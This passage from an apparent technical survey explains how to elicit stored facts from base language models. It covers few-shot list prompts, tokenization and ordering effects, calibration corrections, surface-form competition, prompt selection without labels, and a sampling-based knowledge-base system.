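$$\text{pred} = \underset{y \,\in\, \{y^*\} \cup \mathcal{Y}}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta\big(y \mid \sigma(x, r)\big),$$

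and its accuracy is the share of facts for which this choice is *y*\*. The wrong candidates are objects of other facts with the same relation. A birth date competes with 99 other birth dates, so the model can't succeed just by knowing that the answer is a date, and a blind guess is right 1% of the time.

Free generation is a harder test than multiple choice because the correct object must be more probable than every other continuation. A model whose most probable continuation is a comma can still pass the multiple-choice test, so the two scores can differ even when the underlying facts are the same.

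Running 100 candidates for every fact takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues also made a faster version that puts many test facts into one list of 100 known ones. From the 50th known fact onward, they insert a test fact with one of its candidate answers after every five known facts. Most of the inserted candidates are wrong and stay in the prompt, so this version relies on the correct facts in between to keep the pattern intact.

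### Why one pair is not enough

The German physicist Peter Grünberg was born in 1939 and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2007. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one example of a name and birth year, followed by Grünberg's name, the model continued with 2007. With four examples, it continued with 1939.

Someone who had tried only the short list would have concluded that the model didn't know Grünberg's birth year. Its answer was a true fact about him, but not the one the list was meant to elicit. A single name and year can belong to many kinds of list, including prizes, deaths and first publications. Each added pair rules out some of these. For example, a list of prize years would not pair four laureates with their birth years.

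The account by Xie and colleagues shows how this could happen. To use invented numbers, suppose that a list of laureates and years can give only prize years or birth years, and that prize years are at first nine times as likely. Suppose also that each pair is four times as probable in a list of birth years as in a list of prize years. The ratio is only four because the model is unsure of some laureates' dates.

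| Pairs in the prompt | Odds of birth year to prize year | Probability of birth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 256 : 9 | 0.97 |

After one pair, the prize year is still the better bet. After four, it has almost no weight left.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. "France Paris Spain Madrid" could be a list of capitals or of largest cities, and adding twenty more pairs in which the capital is also the largest city wouldn't settle which. "Australia Canberra Turkey Ankara" rules out largest cities, because neither Canberra nor Ankara is the largest city in its country. An experimenter can keep the list short by choosing examples for which the likely relations give different answers.

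### How many examples, and how good they have to be

Wu and colleagues tested the design on the birth years of Nobel laureates, using a dataset of 954 people. They varied the number of examples, drew them at random five times and tested several models on 900 laureates. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose and depended less on the particular examples drawn. The more accurate models needed fewer examples to reach 95% of the accuracy they had with 50. Wu and colleagues suggest that less knowledgeable models need more examples to infer the relation, which makes sense if a pair is informative only when the model knows something about the person in it. They used 50 examples in their main tests, by which point accuracy had levelled off.

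They then measured the probability of each birth year in a single list of 200 laureates, given all the pairs before it. In Mistral-7B, this probability rose early in the list and settled at about 85% on average. Some birth years further down the list still had a low probability, which suggests uncertainty about those particular people.

Next, they replaced 40 of the 200 pairs with invented people and invented birth years. The model gave these years probabilities close to zero, as expected if it had stored nothing about these people. The probabilities for the real laureates' birth years hardly changed, whether the invented pairs were scattered through the list or grouped in a block.

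When Wu and colleagues instead kept 40 real laureates but changed their birth years, the probabilities of the correct years around them fell sharply, especially when the wrong pairs were consecutive. Unlike an invented person, a known laureate with the wrong year is evidence that the list does not pair people with their birth years.

Whether a list works despite including unknown people depends on its other entries. In the test with 40 invented people, the 160 real laureates were enough to establish the relation. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, every pair was unknown to the model, and it failed to give the right answer. Such a list still shows that a year should follow a name, but if the model can't check any of the pairs against what it has stored, it has little basis for telling a birth year from a prize year. In the invented calculation above, each pair would be equally probable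 under both relations, so the odds would stay at one to nine regardless of the list's length.

This is a practical problem for obscure subjects. Someone testing a model on minor medieval bishops might fill the list with other minor medieval bishops, and a failure could then mean that the model didn't infer the relation from the examples. Adding a few famous bishops would help distinguish this from the model lacking the fact being tested. The experimenter can also check the examples by looking at the probability the model gave to each object in the list.

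The harm from wrong years does not necessarily contradict the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels do little harm, because the tasks and measurements differ. A model can infer the task from the words "positive" and "negative" alone, but in a birth-year list it relies on how names and years are paired. Wu and colleagues also measured a drop in an answer's probability. An answer can become less probable and still be the most probable one, so their result does not show how many answers would have changed.

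### Lists compared with worded prompts

Wu and colleagues compared lists with worded prompts on 12 relations that also appear in the work of Jiang and colleagues. For each relation, they drew three prompts written by people and three that Jiang and colleagues had mined from Wikipedia.

| Prompt | Free generation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list of examples | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Written by people | 0.45 | 0.71 |
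| Mined from text | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The list's lead over human-written prompts shrinks from 16 points in free generation to 7 in multiple choice. The multiple-choice test supplies the form of the answer, so more than half of the lead may come from the examples showing the model that form. The remaining 7 points are better evidence that the list brings out more facts, though the worded prompts were not a strong baseline. Wu and colleagues drew them at random, whereas Jiang and colleagues got their best results by selecting and combining prompts. Some of the mined prompts are close to nonsense, such as "rock band from" as a cue for a country's capital. Even the human-written prompts for "manufacturer" include "is represented by music label", which seems to belong to a different relation.

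The comparison also changes two things at once, because the lists added examples as well as removing the wording. Wu and colleagues separated these using the relation "original broadcaster", which links a program to the channel that first showed it. They kept the number of examples the same but replaced the space between each subject and object with a phrase, such as "was originally aired on" or "premiered on". Accuracy was about the same with all six phrases as with a space, including a mined phrase that was just "2021".

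The advantage therefore seems to come from the examples, and leaving out the words adds little beyond convenience. This evidence comes from only one relation, but it suggests that complete sentences, like those in Khalil and Mourad's lake prompt, work nearly as well. A bare list is still easier to apply to 50 relations, since nobody has to write or check 50 sets of phrases.

### Where the method stops

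Wu and colleagues tested open models from 2024 or earlier, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The best of them, Llama2-70B, chose the right object 85% of the time. Chat versions nearly always scored below base versions. Larger and newer models may need fewer examples or recover more easily from wrong ones, so the figure of 50 examples needs to be retested before it is applied to a current model.

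The facts came from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and covered 50 relations with at least 500 facts and 100 different objects each. Average accuracy ranged from 99% for publication dates to 12% for "student of". The 99% is suspiciously high, because the models included one with only 70 million parameters, which averaged 31% over all relations and is unlikely to have memorized nearly every date. Some titles may contain the year, or the right dates may have differed in format from the wrong ones. Average accuracy on dates of birth was 67%, which seems more likely to reflect what the models had memorized.

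Common answers can also inflate scores. If most of the 50 examples for "native language" end in "French", the model learns from the list that "French" is a good guess. The invented-name check from the Conti example detects this too, as does comparing the model's score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

Lucky guesses also complicate comparisons between models. Wu and colleagues took the facts that the smallest model in a family got right and calculated what share of them the largest model also got right. The average was 80% for Llama 2 but only 40% for Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same data. They conclude that models of different sizes remember different facts even after the same training. This may be true, but lucky guesses by the smallest model would also lower this share.

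A more basic limit is that someone must already know the right answers for the examples. It is easy to find 50 correct pairs for birth years or capitals, but that many may not exist for a specialized relation. If nobody knows any right answers, an experimenter can't build the list.

### Extending a pattern and answering a question

Wu and colleagues end by asking what it means for a model to know a fact. If a model continues the prompt "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", this shows that it relates Berlin to Germany as it relates Paris to France, but not that it connects this relation with the English word "capital" or the German word "Hauptstadt". The prompt "The capital of Germany is" tests the connection with the word "capital", but a correct answer does not show that the model treats Berlin and Paris as parallel cases.

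Researchers can look inside a model while it extends a list. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a test that labels Germany with "Berlin", leaves the label for Japan blank, and checks whether "Berlin" brings up the word "capital" in the model's internal processing. In similar tests on other tasks, the models appeared to recognize the task in this sense for some datasets but not for others. On film reviews, for example, the word "sentiment" did not show up clearly. A model may therefore be able to extend some patterns without internally producing the word that a person would use for them.

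In their tests, Wu and colleagues got more facts out of models by giving examples than by naming the relation, so a list is the better choice for finding out how much a model has stored. They don't rank one kind of knowing above the other, though, and neither prompt guarantees that the model can use the fact elsewhere. A model might complete both prompts with "Berlin" and still give the wrong city when asked where the German parliament is.

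## How wording, order and layout change the result

A base model predicts from the exact tokens it receives, so edits that wouldn't affect a person's answer, such as adding a space at the end of a prompt or putting a heading in capital letters, can change its completion. Paraphrasing the prompt or reordering its demonstrations can also change it. The effects are largest when a model sorts texts under a few labels. They are smaller when several demonstrations are used to elicit facts, but can still distort a comparison between models.

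### A space at the end of the prompt

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give the example of a base model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Adding a space after "is" changes the continuation to "1300KM from Spain...".

The cause is tokenization, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Llama tokenizers usually attach the space between two words to the second word, so "Paris" and the space before it form a single token.

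| Text | Last tokens |
|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris" | " France", " is", " Paris" |
| "The capital of France is " | " France", " is", " " |

After the second prompt, the model would have to write "Paris" without its leading space. A lone space followed by a word is rare in the training data because the tokenizer normally joins the two. Numbers are the exception, so digits are likely to come after a lone space. The reply about kilometers is therefore a reasonable prediction, and isn't evidence that the model hasn't learned the capital of France.

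Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in an earlier study, in which base models judged answers true or false, ended with a trailing space. With that space, the most likely next tokens were mostly numbers. Removing it improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no demonstrations and more when it had randomly labeled ones. Even when the prompt ended with a space, the models gave more probability to "True" and "False" with a leading space than without one, so a scoring program that counted only the versions without a leading space would have missed most of the relevant probability.

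If this explanation is right, a trailing space should reduce accuracy more in a test of capitals, where the answers are words, than in a test of birth years. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the model knows dates better than places. To avoid this, the tester can tokenize the prompt together with an expected answer and end the prompt just before the answer's first token.

### The order of demonstrations

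*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. With one negative and then one positive demonstration, a version with 2.7 billion parameters labeled 88.5% of the test sentences correctly. Swapping the two demonstrations cut accuracy to 51.3%, about what guessing would achieve. With four demonstrations, reordering them could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

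Neither longer prompts nor larger models reliably solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues still found high variance with 16 demonstrations. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found order effects even in the largest models of the time, and showed that a good order for one model need not be good for another. *Order Matters* (2025) likewise reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find. Using the same order for two models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

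These results also count against the strict Bayesian account, since independent examples should provide roughly the same evidence about the task in any order.

Accuracy seems to be less sensitive to the choice and order of demonstrations on factual recall than on sentiment classification. Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across five random sets of four demonstrations. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 10.2 points on SST-2, a sentiment test, but 3.8 on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank fact test from which they used only the relations with the blank at the end. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation on LAMA was 2.4 points with four demonstrations and 1.0 with eight. The sets differed in both the choice and the order of demonstrations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of order on factual recall.

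### Three biases towards certain answers

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases:

- **Majority label bias** favors answers that appear often in the demonstrations. On LAMA, 50.2% of the smaller model's predictions repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, although only 24.7% should have.
- **Recency bias** favors answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative review, the model labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On LAMA, it overused the answers from the first two demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14.3 and the fourth by 16.1.
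- **Common token bias** favors words that are frequent in the training text. On LAMA, the model often predicted common names such as "America" when the right answer was rarer. In a test with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The majority label bias also explains how a demonstration can lower accuracy. On the 14-topic test, the smaller model averaged 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the single label it had seen.

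When testing a model on a list of facts, it helps to choose demonstrations with varied answers and to shuffle them for each test item. Shuffling spreads the recency bias over different answers but doesn't reduce the bias toward common tokens. A birthplace in an obscure village is therefore still harder to test for than one in London, even if the model has stored both.

### Correcting for bias with an empty input

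Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction that needs no labeled data. They keep the prompt and its demonstrations but replace the test item with something uninformative, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label the same probability, so any difference is an estimate of the bias. They divide each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty one:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{prompt}, x)}{p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \text{N/A})}.$$

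The label with the highest score becomes the answer. In one of their prompts, "N/A" received 61.8% for "Positive", leaving 38.2% for "Negative". Suppose a real review gets 58% and 42% (invented numbers). Without the correction, the answer is "Positive". With it, the scores are

$$\frac{0.58}{0.618} \approx 0.94 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.42}{0.382} \approx 1.10,$$

so the answer becomes "Negative". The review was less positive than no review at all. With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. A review that scores 90% stays positive.

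For prompts that ask for facts, Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with a placeholder, as in "N/A was born in". The correction helped GPT-3 most when the prompt had no demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 175-billion-parameter model on LAMA and on AGNews, which asks for the topic of a news story.

| Demonstrations | LAMA, uncorrected | LAMA, corrected | AGNews, uncorrected | AGNews, corrected |
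|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 30.1 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| 1 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 62.1 | 77.1 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| 8 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 79.1 | 84.3 |

Correcting the probabilities improved every score on AGNews. On LAMA, the correction made almost no difference once the prompt included a demonstration, while four demonstrations raised the uncorrected score by 38.5 points. Someone eliciting facts from a large base model would therefore gain much more from adding a few demonstrations than from correcting the probabilities.

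The correction also depends on which empty input is used, and that choice is arbitrary. On SST-2 with one demonstration, the correction raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, and to 79.4% with "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later method that builds the empty input from random words in the task's own texts. It also reports that both methods can estimate the bias badly when the task involves several sentences.

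Equal probabilities are the wrong target if some answers really are more common. After "N/A was born in", a model should give London a higher probability than a village, because more people are born in London. Dividing an answer's probability by its probability after this "N/A" prompt discounts lucky guesses of "London", but also makes the model less likely to answer "London" for people who were born there.

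### Capitals, separators and the type of model

Changes in layout can also change an answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs moved a model's choice from dogs to chickens. The paper cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who also found that changes with no effect on meaning can alter a model's output.

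Qin and colleagues wanted to detect instability even when the answer stays the same, so they measured how words in the question combine to affect the prediction. They mask different sets of words and record *v*, the log odds that the model gives the right answer. For the words "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

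This is the part of the effect that needs both words. The same alternating sum extends to larger sets. If an interaction has the value *a* under one layout and *b* under another, its relative change is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\left(|a|+|b|\right)/2}.$$

The relative change in an interaction is 0 if its value stays the same and 2 if its sign flips. In the question about animals, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a relative change of about 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a relative change of 2. A model's sensitivity score is the average relative change over its stronger interactions, after rescaling.

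They tested 50 open models with five layouts that differed in capitals, colons and option markers. Scores ranged from 1.268 to 1.752, so even the steadiest model changed considerably inside. Instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base versions in 14 of 15 pairs, including these:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.507 | 1.433 |
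| Llama 3 8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.752 | 1.631 |
| OLMoE 7B (the exception) | 1.711 | 1.723 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on instructions teaches a model what a template is for, so it can focus on the question. But the difference between base and fine-tuned models depends on the measure. When they used cosine similarity to compare the models' final internal states under different layouts, the base model was steadier in 8 of the 15 pairs. They consider such measures too coarse. Their own score is more relevant here because it tracks how often a model gives the same answer under different layouts, but it doesn't directly show how much accuracy would change.

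They also conclude that larger models are less sensitive. This holds for the Llama 2 base models, whose scores fall from 1.716 at 7 billion parameters to 1.628 at 13 billion and 1.507 at 70 billion. The trend is less clear in other base models. The Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters both score 1.555, and the score for the first OLMo series rises from 1.632 at 1 billion parameters to 1.699 at 7 billion. Most of the evidence for the size trend comes from instruction-tuned models.

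Adding demonstrations lowered sensitivity to formatting in every model tested this way, and for most models the first demonstration had the largest effect. One example may be enough to establish the task, after which capitals and colons matter less. That would fit the separator test by Wu and colleagues, in which the phrase between subject and object made little difference. But a stable answer can still be wrong, because a model that always repeats the one label it has seen, as GPT-3 tended to, would give the same answer in every layout.

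### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have overstated prompt sensitivity by scoring answers too rigidly. They gave seven instruction-tuned models six tests, each with 12 versions of the prompt. Researchers usually score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Hua and colleagues also had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

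With the usual method, which uses option probabilities, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, but half a point with the judge. The rankings of four open models also varied more between prompts with option probabilities. The average rank correlation across pairs of prompts was 0.30, compared to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means the same ranking every time.

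One of their prompts, which asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, suggests a likely reason. A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point are a poor guide to its eventual answer. The judge avoids this problem because it scores the whole reply. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rule-based scoring that recognized equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, so stable scoring doesn't always require a language model.

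Some answers remained unstable even with better scoring. When people checked a sample of replies, they reached the same verdict under all 12 prompts for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others and leave the average almost unchanged, so a stable average is not reliable evidence of whether a model has stored a particular fact.

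Hua and colleagues tested no base models, but part of their argument probably applies to them. Researchers often score base models by the probabilities of a few answer tokens, even though the model may be about to write something other than an answer, such as the description of the survey in the QSTN run. Qin and colleagues' measure also starts from the probability of the right answer token. Some of the extra sensitivity they found in base models could therefore reflect changes in how likely the model is to answer at all, rather than in which answer it favors.

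The biases found by Zhao and colleagues are harder to explain this way. If GPT-3 repeats the last demonstration's answer when asked to complete someone's birthplace, even a lenient judge will mark it wrong. The explanation partly fits their sentiment results. For one biased prompt, raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy, so the probabilities separated positive from negative reviews well, although this was not visible at the default cutoff. But the model would still have written the wrong word for many reviews.

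Scoring by probability isn't always less stable. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, human-written prompts came closer to lists in multiple choice, which compared the probabilities of whole answers, than in free generation. To test the dispute directly, researchers could give base models many layouts and score each one both by option probabilities and by a judge that reads the completion up to the stopping mark. Until someone does this, rigid scoring plausibly explains part of the sensitivity reported in base models, but not all of it.

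### Choosing prompts without labels

A tester with enough questions whose answers are known can try several prompts and keep the most accurate. To find a good order for the prompt's examples without additional labeled data, Lu and colleagues had the model generate artificial test items. They then chose between orders using the entropy of the model's predictions on these items, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

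Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose between prompt templates using real, unlabeled items. They select the template with the highest mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers. Let *f*(*x*) be the prompt that a template makes from an item *x*, let *Y* be the answer, and let *H* be entropy. For *N* items, the estimate is

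$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(Y \mid f(x_i))\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(P(Y \mid f(x_i))\big).$$

The first term is high when the model uses all the answers across the whole set, and the second is low when it is confident about each item. A good template should therefore produce answers that are confident but vary with the input. This example uses invented numbers for one positive and one negative review, with entropy in bits.

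| Template | "Positive" for the positive review | "Positive" for the negative review | First term | Second term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leans positive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separates the reviews | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Separates them the wrong way | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The criterion rules out the first two templates but doesn't distinguish between the last two, because it never uses the correct answers. The same problem arises when eliciting facts. A prompt that reliably elicits the years laureates won their prizes could score as well as one that elicits their birth years, so the tester still has to check that the template elicits the intended relation.

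Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets and tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and similar models. On the largest GPT-3, their method for choosing a template without labels closed on average 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's. It chose the best template on three datasets and beat the average on all eight. Even with only two unlabeled items, it chose templates that were much better than average. It was less reliable for smaller models and for tasks on which no template did much better than chance.

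Sorensen and colleagues justify rewarding confidence partly by arguing that GPT-3 is probably well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Lu and colleagues used the same average entropy for individual items but, according to Sorensen and colleagues, favored prompts for which it was high, meaning that the model was less confident. Although one method chooses templates and the other chooses orders, their opposite treatment of confidence on individual items is a reason to check either method against a few known answers before trusting it on a new model.

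Combining prompts reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. Sorensen and colleagues found that combining the five templates with the highest mutual information did at least as well as combining all 20 on seven of the eight datasets, with a quarter of the computation. They also count variants with different capitalization or a leading space toward an answer's probability, which avoids some of the problems caused by the same word having separate tokens.

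### What to report

*POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that the documents announcing widely used models often don't analyze it. Without that analysis, readers can't tell whether a score is typical. Two testers could correctly measure the same GPT-3 model on the same review task with different prompts, and one could report 54% and the other 93%.

A useful report gives the exact prompts, including their spaces, line breaks and demonstrations in order. It states how many prompts the testers tried, gives the average, lowest and highest scores as well as the chosen prompt's score, and explains how they chose that prompt. If they picked the most accurate of 20, they should measure its accuracy again on items they didn't use to choose it, because its high score may be partly luck. If they chose it by mutual information, they should say which unlabeled items they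 used.

A report should also state the scoring rule, because Hua and colleagues got very different results for the same models when they changed it. For individual facts, the most useful addition is the share of items that get the same verdict under every prompt. Two models can have the same average accuracy even if one gives the same answers under every prompt and the other gets different facts right with each prompt.

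## Turning many completions into one answer

Even with a fixed prompt, a base model spreads its probability over many continuations. To get one answer, an experimenter can generate a single greedy completion, compare the probabilities of candidate answers, or draw many samples and count how often each answer appears. These methods can give different answers from the same model predictions.

Suppose a prompt ends just before the name of the city where the International Court of Justice sits, and the model assigns these invented probabilities: 0.35 to "Amsterdam", 0.30 to "The Hague", 0.24 to the Dutch name "Den Haag" and 0.001 to the old formal name "'s-Gravenhage". Every likely continuation starts with a different token, so greedy decoding gives "Amsterdam". Comparing the probabilities of the four names also gives "Amsterdam". But 54.1% of samples will name the right city in some form, so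 counting samples gives The Hague if someone groups its names first.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this grouping as a rule *B* that assigns each completion *z* to an answer *a*. The probability of an answer is then the sum over all its wordings:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=a} P(z \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every wording, but the share of samples that fall under *a* estimates the sum.

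Each method has a weakness. A greedy completion doesn't show whether the model gave it a probability of 35% or 95%. Comparing candidates requires a list, which may not include the right answer. Counting takes many runs of the model and can miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples. The most frequent answer can also be wrong even when the right one is among the samples. In Khalil and Mourad's probe on 100 areas, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the right figure most often for 88 of them and at least once for 95.

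### When wordings compete

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described how different wordings of the same answer take probability from one another. One of its multiple-choice questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. This leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong but common phrase like "Puddle" can receive more probability. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

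Their correction is similar to the one by Zhao and colleagues, but it also works when each question has its own answer options. The neutral text is a short phrase from the same kind of task, such as "? the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

The score measures how much the question raises the probability of that exact wording. In the example of the court, with invented probabilities for the neutral text, it works like this:

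| Answer | After the question | After the neutral text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amsterdam" | 0.35 | 0.02 | 17.5 |
| "The Hague" | 0.30 | 0.004 | 75 |
| "'s-Gravenhage" | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 50 |

Both names for The Hague now beat "Amsterdam", although one of them is 350 times less probable than "Amsterdam" after the question.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the correction with the raw probability and with the average log probability per token, which reduces the penalty on long answers. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the largest GPT-3 model without demonstrations.

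| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

With this model, the correction came first or tied for first on 62.5% of their datasets. It did badly on ARC-Easy, where many right answers are stock phrases and the division penalizes common phrases. HellaSwag mostly tests whether an ending makes sense in itself, so an ending's own probability is useful evidence, and dividing it out makes results worse.

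To check that competition between wordings caused the low accuracy of raw probabilities, they reversed the questions in COPA. Normally the model scores "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version it scores "the bar closed" after each of the two reasons, so the scored text is always the same and no wordings compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20 in the normal version and left it at about −12 in the reversed one. This shows that wording affects the normal scores, but the evidence that competition explains their low accuracy is weaker. Across eight model sizes, reversing the questions raised accuracy for four, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the two largest.

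Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change a result at all. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other texts. Even if every one of those texts were a synonym for "puddle", it would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, competition can't change the choice if

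$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\text{top option} \mid x) - P(\text{second option} \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over the listed options ℓ. An experimenter can check this for every question without knowing any synonyms.

Listing the options in the prompt and adding even one demonstration made the models assign much more probability to those options. But showing the options substantially lowered accuracy for two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie, so getting a base model to use the expected wording doesn't ensure that it chooses correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that Holtzman's correction generally reduced accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing the options. For lists of facts, the correction is probably most useful when names have many variants and the prompt has no demonstrations. It is probably less useful for years, because they have few variants and demonstrations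 usually settle their format.

### A system built on repeated completions

Khalil and Mourad's entry in the LM-KBC 2026 task uses sampling instead of candidate lists. AKBC (2026), the workshop that hosted the task, lists it third among the winning teams. The system runs on the base version of Gemma 3 27B and uses prompts like the one for lakes for all six relations.

| Relation | Unfinished line | Demonstrations | Samples | Score |
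|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | Countries sharing a land border with X: | 12 | 128 | 0.958 |
| Stock exchanges | X stock exchange listings: | 12 | 256 | 0.872 |
| Area | The total area of X is | 5 | 64 | 0.820 |
| City of death | City where X died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026): | 12 | 128 | 0.570 |
| Award winners | Recipients of X: | 4 | 64 | 0.338 |
| Venue capacity | The seating capacity of X is | 5 | 64 | 0.316 |

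The overall score of 0.684 averages over individual subjects, and only 10 of the 475 test subjects are awards, so the poor result on awards hardly affects it. With so few subjects, the awards score of 0.338 is only a rough figure. Even with 100 subjects per relation, scores differed noticeably between data splits. For example, area scored 0.900 on the validation data and 0.820 on the test data.

For the two numeric relations, the demonstrations include one value from each fifth of the training data's range, so that the prompt doesn't suggest large or small numbers. The program reads one number off each sample. It then takes each sampled number *c* in turn, collects all samples within 5% of it, and answers with the median of the largest group:

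$$C(c) = \{v_i : |v_i - c| \le 0.05\,c\}, \qquad \hat v = \text{median of the largest } C(c).$$

The organizers accept any figure within 5% of the reference, and the system counts votes with the same tolerance. Suppose eight samples for a lake's area are 900, 900, 1120, 1140, 1150, 1160, 1180 and 2300 square kilometers (invented numbers). An ordinary vote gives 900, the only figure that occurs twice. The system answers 1150 because five samples are within 5% of it, between 1092.5 and 1207.5.

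The wording may partly explain the low score on venues. AKBC defines capacity as the highest published number of spectators, whether seated or in total, but the unfinished line refers only to seating capacity. The demonstrations use the official figures, but five examples may not be enough to convey that definition.

For the other relations, an answer can contain several names or none. The system calculates each name's support, which is the share of samples that include it, and keeps every name whose support reaches a threshold. In another invented example, 190 of a company's 256 samples mention Frankfurt, 80 mention London and 20 mention New York, while others read "none". The supports are 0.74, 0.31 and 0.08, so a threshold of 0.30 gives Frankfurt and London, 0.40 gives Frankfurt alone, and 0.80 gives the empty set.

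The scoring rule decides which threshold is best. If *S* is the predicted set, *G* the correct one and *T* the number of names they share, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{|S| + |G|}.$$

The score is 1 if both sets are empty and 0 if only one is. If the company is listed only in Frankfurt, predicting both exchanges scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, and predicting Frankfurt alone scores 1. If it is listed on both exchanges, predicting both scores 1, and predicting Frankfurt alone scores 0.67. Khalil and Mourad choose each relation's threshold to maximize the score on the training data, and refit it whenever they change the number of samples or demonstrations.

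Long answer sets call for low thresholds because of how the score is calculated. Adding a name that is right with probability *p* changes the expected score from 2*T*/(|*S*| + |*G*|) to 2(*T* + *p*)/(|*S*| + |*G*| + 1), which is an improvement exactly when *p* is more than half the current score. On an award where the system scores 0.34, a name with an 18% chance of being right is worth adding. For a place of death, a guess raises the expected score only if the city is more likely to be right than the person is to have no recorded place of death. About 40% of the people in that relation are alive, and the fitted threshold was 40% of samples. Anyone filling a real database should set higher thresholds than these, because a wrong entry there usually does more harm than a missing one.

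### How much the extra samples help

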